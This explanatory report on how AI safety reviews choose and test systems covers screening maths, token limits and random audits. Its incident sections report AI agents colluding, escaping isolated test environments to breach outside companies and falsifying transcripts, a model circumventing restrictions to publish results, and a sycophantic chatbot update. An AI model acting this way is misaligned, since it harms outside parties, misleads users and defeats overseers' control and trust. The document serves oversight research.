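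Reviewers can also lower the screen's threshold to make it more cautious. If it then catches 95% of the hazardous systems but flags 40% of the harmless ones, about 43 systems go to intensive review, and the whole process finds 4.3 hazards in 307 weeks.

The largest waste in the original example is the 114 weeks reviewers spend on false alarms. Halving the length of the screening test would save 25 weeks, while halving the number of false alarms would save 57. Even a screening test that took a full week per system would reduce the total slightly, to 181 weeks, if the extra time halved the false alarms.

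Better statistics can reduce the computing needed for the screen. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a free tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate of a model's performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. In nine trial settings on public benchmarks, it saved between 57% and 97% of the planned runs with little effect on the scores. Evaluations with fewer planned repetitions would save less. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because a rare success may be what evaluators need to find in a safety test.

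### When both stages miss the same systems

The figure of 3.6 hazards assumes that the 80% and 90% catch rates apply to every kind of hazard. Testers usually have to estimate these rates from problems they already know how to trigger. Suppose two of the five hazardous systems show their dangerous ability only when they work on a task for much longer than either stage allows. The screen catches 80% of the other three, or 2.4, and the intensive review finds 90% of those, or about 2.2. The reviewers miss 2.8 hazards, twice as many as they expected. Giving all 100 systems the six-week intensive review would still find only 2.7.

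A longer intensive review wouldn't solve this problem, because the two hidden systems would never reach it. The screen needs some way to detect them too.

It is sometimes harmless for the two stages to miss the same systems. If the screen really catches 80% of all hazards and the intensive review 90%, then at best the review confirms everything the screen catches, which gives 4.0 hazards instead of 3.6. Nothing extra is lost when the screen misses a system that the intensive review would also have missed. The harm comes from trusting catch rates that apply only to visible problems. Reviewers who check the screen by intensively reviewing a few of the systems it cleared won't notice this mistake, because both methods overlook the same ability.

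Limits on computation are a well-documented example. Evaluators usually stop an AI agent after a fixed number of tokens. When AISI raised the limit on its collection of narrow cyber tasks, for about 8% of the tasks, models needed at least 10 million tokens each, and for some they needed as many as 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million. AISI had earlier measured progress on the narrow tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. At that limit, the median Zero Energy run would have ended about 3% of the way through.

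Short test runs underestimate newer models more, because newer models make better use of extra computation. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Screening with short runs could therefore clear a model that can do hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 14 hours.

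The problem doesn't affect every kind of test. Extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual computation limit. Short runs may therefore be enough to screen the hospital assistant's advice but not the network agent.

AISI is trying to establish "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model keeps solving harder tasks as it gets more computation. It is also working on ways to predict the results of long runs from shorter ones, which would be especially useful for screening. Optstop can't by itself fix runs that end too soon, because it only reduces the number of repetitions. Repeating such runs gives a precise estimate of how the model performs within that limit, but not of what it could do with more computation.

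Tests can also miss harms because of the setting they assume. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026) recommends tiered testing where resources are short, but argues that tests designed in Western settings can miss routes to severe harm in African countries, where infrastructure is often more fragile and interdependent. Adding another tier won't reveal those routes if every tier assumes Western infrastructure.

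### How a tight budget delays the warning

Limited testing can also delay the discovery of a dangerous ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this delay mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They put danger on a single scale and estimate an AI system's level by the most severe danger that any test detects. They assume tests can miss an ability but can't detect one that is absent, so the estimate is never too high.

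Suppose a system has reached level y, and regulators want to know when systems pass a threshold y\*. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level between the two, the probability of detecting the crossing is

P = 1 − exp(−k × (y − y\*))

where k is the tests' sensitivity. With k at 0.5, a system one unit past the threshold has a 39% chance of detection, and the chance doesn't reach 90% until the system is 4.6 units past it. Doubling the sensitivity halves that distance to 2.3.

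Under the formula, reviewers need tests for dangers beyond the threshold, because a system can cross it unnoticed if all the good tests are below it. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing investment between tests near the current level of ability and tests for more severe dangers. The single scale is a considerable simplification, since a system can be excellent at hacking but useless at chemistry.

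*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) adds a budget to the model. A task's difficulty is the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and past data suggest that doubling this time roughly doubles the cost of running the test. A full evaluation covers tasks ranging from those the AI system completes 90% of the time to those it completes 10% of the time. Evaluators who can't afford all of these tasks drop the hardest ones first.

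If the shortest task takes 2ᵇ seconds, the longest takes 2ᵘ seconds and the tasks are spread evenly over the doublings in between, the total cost is proportional to

2ᵘ − 2ᵇ

Suppose the tasks range from about an hour (b = 12) to 12 days (u = 20). About half the total cost comes from tasks longer than six days. An evaluator with half the money therefore has to stop at tasks of about six days, and one with a tenth of the money has to stop at tasks of about 30 hours.

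Bova then simulated evaluations every three months from 2025 to 2030 to see when they would detect that AI systems could do tasks about 12 days long. The result depended on how the evaluators scored the tests. One method added up the success rates, giving more weight to harder tasks. When evaluators dropped the hardest tasks, systems could no longer earn those points, so the evaluations detected late or never that systems had reached this level. The other method fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rates to estimate the task length at which a system would succeed half the time. This method detected the change at about the right time even after large budget cuts.

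A delay matters more if abilities are growing quickly. Bova assumed that the length of task AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, but AISI has estimated that for cyber tasks it has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, even with the low token limit. During a six-month delay, the length would grow by about 80% at Bova's rate and about 140% at AISI's.

The fitted curve probably looks better in the simulation than it would in practice, because Bova generated the test results from the same kind of curve. The curve can estimate results for long tasks that evaluators leave out, but it can't correct for runs that end too soon, which look like failures and lower the estimate. AISI fits a similar curve to its cyber results, and its estimate for the best models still rose from 2 hours to 14 hours when it raised the token limit. Evaluators with little money should therefore probably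 run fewer long tasks and let each run finish.

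## Risks and cases that the checklists missed

A test can reveal a danger only if somebody thinks to include it and runs it on the right version of the right system. Reviews have gone wrong in four ways. The checklist may have no factor for the harm, or it may have the factor but somebody records the wrong value. The system may fall outside the review's scope, either because of the label its developer gives it or because it does harm before the review is due to start. The developer may also change the system after the review.

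Reviewers need to know which of these happened, because the remedies are different. Adding internet access to the list of risk factors, for example, won't help a company that already has it on the list but wrongly believes that its test computers are offline.

### A harm without a test

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to please its users instead of giving them honest answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was clearly more sycophantic than the last. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company thought this could harm users' mental health.

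ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare effect could have reached many people. If, hypothetically, one user in 100,000 made a harmful decision with the chatbot's encouragement, that would be 5,000 people in a week.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before launch. Automated tests covered mathematics, programming, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered high-stakes questions on topics like suicide and health. Staff experts talked to the model, and a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people react to two versions of a product.

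None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company also had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the launch process. Sycophancy was therefore an unknown risk only in a weak sense, since people at the company knew about the harm but nobody had written a launch test for it.

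The A/B test made matters worse. It relied on user approval, which was a poor way to check for excessive agreeableness because people often like a chatbot that agrees with them. OpenAI thinks the same preference helped cause the problem. In training, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the good test results instead and launched the update. By 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began withdrawing the update the next day.

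Afterwards, the company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over issues such as deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. For some releases, it planned an early trial with volunteers.

A general risk score probably wouldn't have caught the GPT-4o update. In the earlier worked example, the chatbot update came third of four systems under every formula, and the GPT-4o update would have looked similar, with a huge number of users but little autonomy. That update changed how GPT-4o talked to people, which none of the four factors in that example measures.

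### A factor with the wrong value

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). An outside partner's test environment was accidentally connected to the internet, according to Tolomia's *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Access to tools and networks is a standard risk factor, but the people running these tests were wrong about how much access the models had.

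The tests were exercises in which a model attacks a simulated target. They measured what the models could do, but were designed on the mistaken assumption that the models could do it only inside the simulation. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the models also proceeded as if they could act only inside the simulation.

The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic did not start searching its records until 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed a similar event. It found all three incidents by the next day.

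Spot checks of the records would probably have missed the affected runs. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, according to Fortune (2026), and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among them. A reader of 1,000 random records would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. It would have been much easier to test directly whether the environment had internet access, for instance by trying to open an outside website from inside it before the tests began.

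Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations the day it noticed possible internet access. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident monitor, also lists a temporary halt in training, stronger security and organisational changes.

Reviewers can guard against such errors by recording where each value came from. In most scores, a system would get the same points for having no internet access whether the developer reported it or the reviewers tested it, although the tested result deserves more trust.

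People sometimes disagree about whether a value is wrong. The US government's suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 seems to have depended on whether users could get past its safeguards. Anthropic replied that nobody had shown it evidence of a broad way to do so, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*.

### A model that didn't count as frontier

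In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, the company's public report on a model's safety tests. CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* notes that OpenAI had published system cards for earlier fine-tuned models, which are existing models that have been trained further.

OpenAI's explanation was that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. According to Windows Central, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model. A spokesperson referred CyberScoop to the company's Preparedness Framework, which requires a full evaluation only if a model could plausibly reach one of its danger thresholds.

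Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company had dropped an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models and should have said so more clearly, though he accepted that people can disagree about whether such models need testing. Dominik Jurinčić of SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, objected on more practical grounds. He expected many firms to switch to GPT-4.1 because OpenAI was presenting it as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses.

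OpenAI's reasoning works fairly well for extreme capabilities. If reviewers have found that a stronger model can't help someone build a biological weapon, a weaker one from the same company probably can't either. But a weaker model may still be easier to misuse. When OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May, VentureBeat reported that it had scored 0.23 on StrongReject, a test of resistance to attempts to get around safeguards. Both o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini did better. GPT-4.1 did much better on a set of such attempts written by people, scoring 0.96. Customers would have found these mixed results useful in April.

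GPT-4.1 is an example of a gap in the rules rather than a full missed case, because nobody seems to have traced serious harm to it. Without a system card, outsiders couldn't see which tests OpenAI had run, but that doesn't prove it skipped them.

The label had little to do with how much the product had changed for users. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 percentage points on a benchmark of software tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. A better rule would be to repeat the old model's safety tests on any model that customers are likely to use in its place. Most of those tests already exist, so this would take far less work than an intensive review.

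A developer can also exclude a whole kind of harm from its framework. When OpenAI revised its framework that April, it removed persuasion, which includes disinformation and election interference, from the risks it tests for before release. CyberScoop reports that the company planned instead to detect influence campaigns and control how customers use its models. Fortune (2025) found that safety experts were split over the revision, with some praising its clearer categories and its new emphasis on models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. Dropping a factor can be a sensible way to save time, but a model that became much better at persuasion would no longer trigger a review for that reason.

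### Harm before any release

A review before release can also come too late. In January 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that a powerful model can do damage while its developer is still training it or using it internally. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals nobody gave it. METR wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest.

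Eighteen months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. During cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents that should have been working separately and offline found ways to communicate, reach the internet and enter other companies' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack.

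A review at release would never have examined this model. The harm also happened during a safety evaluation. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their abilities, much as AISI did in Zero Energy. The test ran without ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, which OpenAI later found could make the model over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure.

Test tasks that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident added to the danger. They made up 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Mougan and colleagues point out that such tasks provide little information. Here they also gave very persistent agents a reason to look for ways to cheat. The attack couldn't have improved the agents' scores, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scoring software didn't contain.

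OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. Security staff repaired it and let the tests resume, but the leaders handling the failure didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. According to Axios' summary of the company's technical report in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

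OpenAI also had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but wasn't using it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation using what it had learned from the incident.

The company now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. It has built stronger barriers between its test systems and the internet, and is writing clearer rules about who must report a concern and who can stop a test. After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

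The outside investigation can't show whether these changes address the cause. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning, but the company set the period they could investigate. The earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned changes were out of scope. So outsiders have examined what the agents did in July, but only OpenAI has explained why staff missed the signs in May. METR has called for independent investigations of root causes, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

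The incident also involved a wrong value for one factor, isolation. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and believed it was secure, but the software contained unknown flaws. No simple check would have revealed them, whereas Anthropic could have found its accidental connection by trying to open a website. It is safer to assume that isolation may fail and to monitor what the models do.

Reviewers could follow METR's advice and examine models before wide internal use and before any test with reduced safeguards. This would lengthen the review queue, because companies train models they never release. It would also require access that AISI and CAISI have no legal power to demand.

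### Systems that change after the review

GPT-4o is also the best-documented example of a system that changed after release. OpenAI launched it in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates under the same name in the following year, each with new training. Reviewers who tested the model in May 2024 would have learned little about how it behaved in April 2025.

OpenAI did check the April update, but others who relied on the model had little reason to check it again. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance, and its release notes didn't explain enough about what was new. A school that had approved ChatGPT for its pupils could easily have missed the change. OpenAI now says there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and has promised to describe the known limitations of even minor updates.

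A customer can cause the same problem by replacing the model inside an approved product. SplxAI tested this with a financial advice chatbot that had 11 security rules. The rules were written for GPT-4o and worked fairly well with it, but when SplxAI used them with GPT-4.1, the chatbot was three times as likely to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse, based on more than 1,000 simulated cases.

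Adding OpenAI's advice for the new model to the old instructions didn't solve the problem. Writing new instructions from scratch worked better, but took four to five hours. SplxAI sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from finding problems. A ratio alone also doesn't show how serious the problems are, since an increase from 1% to 3% of cases would matter much less than one from 20% to 60%. Even so, the experiment shows that a safeguard tested with one model may not work with its successor.

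Repeating the whole review after every change would take too much staff time. With five updates a year and a six-week review for each, one team would spend 30 weeks on a single product. A less time-consuming method is to save the tests from the original review, run them automatically on each new version and ask an expert to look at any large differences. This could have caught the financial chatbot's weaker security, but it would have missed the sycophancy because the original tests didn't measure it.

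### Looking for risks that nobody has listed

Reviewers can try to find unknown risks by letting testers explore a system without a fixed list of questions. OpenAI's expert testers did this with GPT-4o, and their unease was the only sign of trouble in the company's account of the checks. That is encouraging, but it is a single case. How much weight such unease deserves depends on how often testers feel it about harmless updates, a figure that OpenAI's account doesn't include. Unease would be a strong warning if testers felt it about one harmless update in 20, but very weak evidence if they felt it about every second one.

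Limited use by a company's own staff has revealed failures that existing tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures in an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model was told to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and published them on a public website.

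OpenAI stopped using the model, turned the unexpected failures into new tests and added software that follows a whole working session instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. But these were the kinds of failure that had inspired the safeguards, so the results don't show that the new tests will catch the next unexpected failure.

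OpenAI similarly based some of the safety tests for its GPT-Live voice models on observations of how people used an earlier voice product. Both examples depend on letting people use a system before anyone knows all its dangers, so the first users need to be few and closely watched.

A company also has to apply what it learns to its other systems. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026 and said that staff had regained access several weeks earlier. So OpenAI had probably already seen one model search for ways around its restrictions when it resumed the cybersecurity tests in July without monitoring the models' reasoning. After finding a new kind of failure, reviewers should ask which other models and tests could have the same problem.

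Outside experts sometimes see risks that a developer's rules exclude. METR's warning in January 2025 described the general problem behind the Hugging Face incident, and SplxAI tested GPT-4.1 within weeks of its release. However, in hindsight it is easy to find the correct warnings and forget those about harms that never happened. SplxAI also worked from 11 existing categories of harm, so its results are better evidence for testing models that a developer leaves out than for searching for unknown harms.

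Outsiders are probably most useful when they know something the developer's staff don't. A teacher may notice that a homework helper discourages pupils from asking adults for help, and an engineer in Nairobi may see a danger to a local power network that someone in London would miss. No study seems to have given the same AI system to insiders and outsiders and counted the new kinds of problem each group found. An institute could run such a study cheaply with a model already on sale.

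The simplest idea is to add an "other concerns" item to the review form, though nobody seems to have tested whether this finds anything either. The two OpenAI cases suggest that noticing a problem is only part of the difficulty. Testers had doubts about GPT-4o before launch, and a team saw the agents' unauthorised communication more than a month before the attack, but the company went ahead in both cases despite having this information.

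An "other concerns" item is therefore useful only if somebody has to respond to it. Reviewers could send each concern to a named person outside the product team, who would have to investigate it or explain in writing why not. If reviewers raised one concern about each of 30 systems out of 100, and each concern took a specialist two days to examine, the work would take 12 weeks, as long as two six-week intensive reviews. That seems worthwhile if even one or two of the concerns turn out to be serious.

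Scoring the concerns would work badly. If "other concerns" had a weight of 0.1 and a scale from 0 to 5, even the most serious concern would add only half a point to a system's score. It is better for a specific concern to trigger a short investigation. The item could still become another box to tick, as Krieger said of earlier self-assessments at Meta, especially if the only people filling it in are a product team that wants to launch soon.

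### Why known failures are a biased sample

Adding whatever reviewers missed in past incidents is an incomplete way to improve a checklist, because an omission usually becomes public only if something goes wrong. The OECD's monitor, for example, lists events that count as incidents or hazards, so a skipped test that harmed nobody wouldn't appear there.

Incident reports alone can't show whether skipping a test makes harm more likely, because they leave out harmless systems, both tested and untested. Suppose developers skip a particular test on 200 systems, and two of those systems later cause harm. Someone who reads only the incident reports sees two harmful systems, both untested, and may conclude that skipping the test is very dangerous. But only 1% of the untested systems caused harm, and the rate may be the same among tested systems.

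Which failures are known also depends on which companies look for them. Anthropic found its April incident in July because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search, and a company that never searches won't find incidents to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic appear often in this section partly because they published detailed accounts of their mistakes. That doesn't mean they are more careless than companies that published nothing.

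Harms that develop slowly are especially likely to go unreported. The flattery in GPT-4o was obvious within days, but a chatbot that gradually made lonely people more dependent on it might never appear in an incident report. Even the records of a well-studied incident can be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

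If reviewers add a factor to a checklist after every publicised incident, the checklist will give too much weight to sudden, visible failures. Before adding a factor, they should check how often it was also present in systems that caused no trouble. To estimate how many dangerous systems they have missed, they need a sample that doesn't depend on reports of harm.

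## Using random reviews and incident data to correct the score

A risk score can look accurate just because nobody examines the systems it ranks low. Reviewers can check for this by also reviewing a random sample of those systems.

### Why the score seems to confirm itself

Suppose reviewers score 100 systems, examine the top 20 and find serious problems in six. All the known problems are in high-scoring systems because the reviewers examined no others, so this result doesn't show how well the score works. They would see the same result whether none of the other 80 systems had a serious problem or 16 did. If 16 did, the score would be only a little better than choosing systems at random, and most of the problems would be in systems that nobody examined.

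This is the selective labels problem. A label is the true outcome of a case, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives the example of a bank, which learns whether a customer would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with bail, where a court that keeps a defendant in jail can't learn whether that person would have returned for trial. AI reviewers are slightly better off than the bank, because a system they pass over still goes on sale, and they may learn of its problem later if it causes harm.

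Medical researchers call a similar problem verification bias. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test. In the earlier screening example, reviewers who examined only the 23 flagged systems would never find a hazard that the screen had missed, so they could easily conclude that it catches 100% of hazards instead of 80%.

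Statisticians often correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving extra weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in it. This doesn't work for a kind of system that reviewers have never examined, because the sample contains no such cases to weight. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even if the data include everything that influenced the original decisions. They suggest using cases on which experts consistently agree. That is reasonable where the experts have a good record, but reviewers who all consider homework helpers harmless may share a blind spot.

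Disagreement between reviewers about which systems to review can also help correct the score. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that someone with a different rule might have labeled a case that another person passed over. AISI, CAISI and the developers all choose systems differently, so they could fill some gaps by pooling their records. But the paper finds that calculating the exact error rate this way requires overly strong assumptions. Pooling also can't help with systems that every reviewer ranks low.

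### What random reviews can establish

If a share p of the low-ranked systems have a serious problem, and a review always detects it, the chance that n random reviews find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Random reviews, none with a finding | Upper limit on the rate of serious problems | Team-weeks, at six weeks a review |
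|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 30 |
| 10 | 26% | 60 |
| 20 | 14% | 120 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 360 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,800 |

A team that works 48 weeks a year would need seven and a half years for 60 reviews and more than 37 years for 300. AISI has evaluated a little over 30 models in total. If AISI and the similar institutes in ten other countries each did one random review a year, they would reach 60 in about five and a half years. By then, most of the early results would be for products that no longer exist.

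Reviews also miss some serious problems. If a review detects only half of them, the upper limit on the rate doubles, and 60 clean reviews show only that the rate is below about 10%. If reviews missed nothing, one finding among the 60 would put the best estimate at 1.7% and the upper limit at just under 8%.

A few random reviews are still worthwhile because they can show that the score is badly wrong. If a fifth of the low-ranked systems had serious problems, ten random reviews of those systems would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. If the rate were 5%, the chance would be 40%. An institute that can do eight intensive reviews a year could reasonably choose the system for one of them at random. That review will usually avert less harm than the one it replaces, and the institute should treat the difference as what it gives up to get the information.

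The lottery doesn't have to give every system the same chance. Reviewers could give systems just below the cutoff a 20% chance and those at the bottom 2%, as long as they record the chances. They can then estimate the total number of systems with serious problems by adding up

1 / πᵢ

for every system in which they find one, where πᵢ is the chance that system i had of getting a review. Suppose the reviewers in the first example also examine eight of the other 80 systems, chosen at random, and find one serious problem. Each of those eight had a 10% chance, so the one finding stands for ten. The estimated total is 6 + 10 = 16 problems, although the reviewers have seen only seven. With so few reviews the estimate is very unstable. It would have been six with no finding among the eight and 26 with two.

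### Cheaper random checks

To save effort on random reviews, reviewers can use a check that is much shorter than an intensive review. It needs to differ from the screening test, because the systems they didn't select for intensive review have usually passed that test already. For example, an expert could explore the system for a week without a fixed list of questions, or give it a few long runs with a high token limit.

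Suppose such a check takes one week, catches 60% of serious problems and wrongly flags 10% of harmless systems. Sixty checks take 60 weeks and produce about six false alarms, and intensive reviews of those six take another 36 weeks. Suppose also that an intensive review confirms 90% of real problems. If none is found, the upper limit on the rate of serious problems is 4.9% / (0.6 × 0.9), or about 9%. Spending the same 96 weeks on 16 intensive reviews that also found none would give a limit of 19%.

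The less intensive check is better only if it catches a good share of the problems. If it caught 20% of them instead of 60%, the limit would be 27%. Reviewers can estimate the catch rate by trying the check on systems in which intensive reviews have already found problems, but they will overestimate it if the undiscovered problems are harder to find.

Checking the facts behind the score takes even less time. A reviewer might need half a day to confirm that a product has the safeguards its developer described and is cut off from the internet as it should be. Sixty of these checks would take six weeks, as long as one intensive review. If none found a serious error, reviewers could be fairly confident that fewer than 5% of the low-scoring forms contain one. But they would learn nothing about dangers the form doesn't cover.

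### What OSHA learned from its lottery

OSHA used both injury rates and random selection to choose which workplaces to inspect. It surveyed between 60,000 and 80,000 workplaces a year in hazardous industries, then put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. Each local office estimated how many of the workplaces on its list it could inspect, and OSHA's software picked that number at random. Johnson and colleagues used the lists from 2001 to 2010 to compare 6,977 cases that the software picked with 9,164 that it didn't.

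The study was inexpensive because employers had already reported the injuries. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) puts its cost at about $153,000, roughly what OSHA spent on 45 inspections.

The published estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection is less certain than it looks. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by one of the study's funders, relies on the analysis the researchers planned in advance, which found 0.8 fewer injuries per inspection and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The lower figure is conservative because, within three years of the lottery, OSHA inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost it, which made the two groups more alike. The published estimate adjusts for this. An earlier study in California, which The Regulatory Review describes, also supports the higher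 figure. It found that random inspections reduced injuries by 9.4%.

The lottery also let the researchers estimate the results of rules that OSHA had never used. They trained statistical models on half of the workplaces in the lottery, tested them on the other half and repeated this with 250 different splits. From this, they estimated that better targeting would have averted about twice as many injuries. Using models trained only on data that OSHA had at the time would have given similar benefits.

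OSHA had ranked workplaces by a single year's injuries from two years earlier. Conversable Economist explains that a four-year average works much better because a normally safe firm can have one bad year by chance, and an inspector who arrives later will find little to fix. AI reviewers should be similarly cautious about moving a developer to the top of the list because of one publicised incident.

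Employers in OSHA's survey report their injuries whether or not an inspector visits, so Johnson and colleagues could check their predictions for workplaces that weren't inspected. The models explained about 70% of the variation in injuries, both among workplaces in the lottery and among those outside it. OSHA therefore had no selective labels problem with injuries and needed the lottery only to measure the effect of inspections. AI reviewers don't have an annual count of the harm each product has done, so they need random reviews even to learn how common the problems are.

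The study can't show what inspections would have found at the safest workplaces, because the lottery included only workplaces with high injury rates. OSHA handles suspiciously good records separately. According to Claims Journal (2025), it may now select workplaces for inspection if their injury rates are markedly below the industry average or if they didn't submit the form. AI reviewers could also occasionally examine systems whose developers report very little risk or leave questions blank.

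### Random and targeted tax audits

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has a more direct solution to selective labels. In addition to its targeted audits, which bring in money, it audits about 15,000 randomly chosen tax returns a year, almost line by line. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS uses only the random audits to estimate how much tax people underpay and to build the risk score that selects returns for targeted audits.

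Henderson and colleagues tested whether one programme could do both jobs. They treated the random audits from 2006 to 2014, which covered more than 10,000 returns a year, as the whole population, and compared several rules for selecting 600 returns from it each year. Each rule used 500 facts from each return and the results of its own earlier audits, which became available after a delay. Selection was entirely random for the first two years because there were no results yet.

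| Rule | Underpaid tax found | Average error in estimated underpayment | Variation between trials | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predicted underpayment | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Same, with about 10% random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |

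Targeting every audit brought in the most revenue but gave the worst estimate of the overall problem. Making about a tenth of the audits random cut the error in that estimate by more than half and reduced revenue by only about 5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, sorts returns into groups by predicted underpayment, picks a group using known probabilities that favour the riskier ones, then picks a return from that group at random. The same 1/πᵢ weights as above correct for the unequal chances. The estimate is right on average but was typically off by about 31% in any single trial. Henderson and colleagues favour estimates without systematic error because American agencies often need them, but an agency that needs a reliable figure every year might prefer a method with a small, steady error.

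The results are encouraging for a regulator with hundreds of cases a year. If a tenth of cases are chosen at random, 600 audits a year include 60 random ones, but eight AI reviews a year include only four every five years. AI reviewers are therefore more likely to get useful numbers from the cheaper checks. The simulation also leaves out how taxpayers might change their behaviour when the audit rules change.

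### The square-root rule for repeated screening

Heavy targeting can also waste effort when reviewers screen the same population repeatedly. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considered a population of N people that includes one wrongdoer. The screeners know the probability pᵢ that person i is the wrongdoer, and at each step they pick someone at random, choosing person i with probability qᵢ. They don't remember whom they have already cleared. If the wrongdoer is person i, finding them takes 1/qᵢ checks on average, so the expected number of checks is

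M = Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

If the screeners treat everyone equally, each qᵢ is 1/N and M equals N. If they screen in proportion to risk, so that qᵢ = pᵢ, every term in the sum is 1 and M is again N. Targeting saves time in finding a high-risk wrongdoer, but the screeners lose all of that time by repeatedly checking high-risk people who are innocent.

The best rule lies between these two. A little more attention to person i reduces M at a rate of pᵢ / qᵢ². M is lowest when this rate is the same for everyone, which happens when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. In Discover's example, a traveller from a group 100 times as likely to contain terrorists should face 10 times as many checks.

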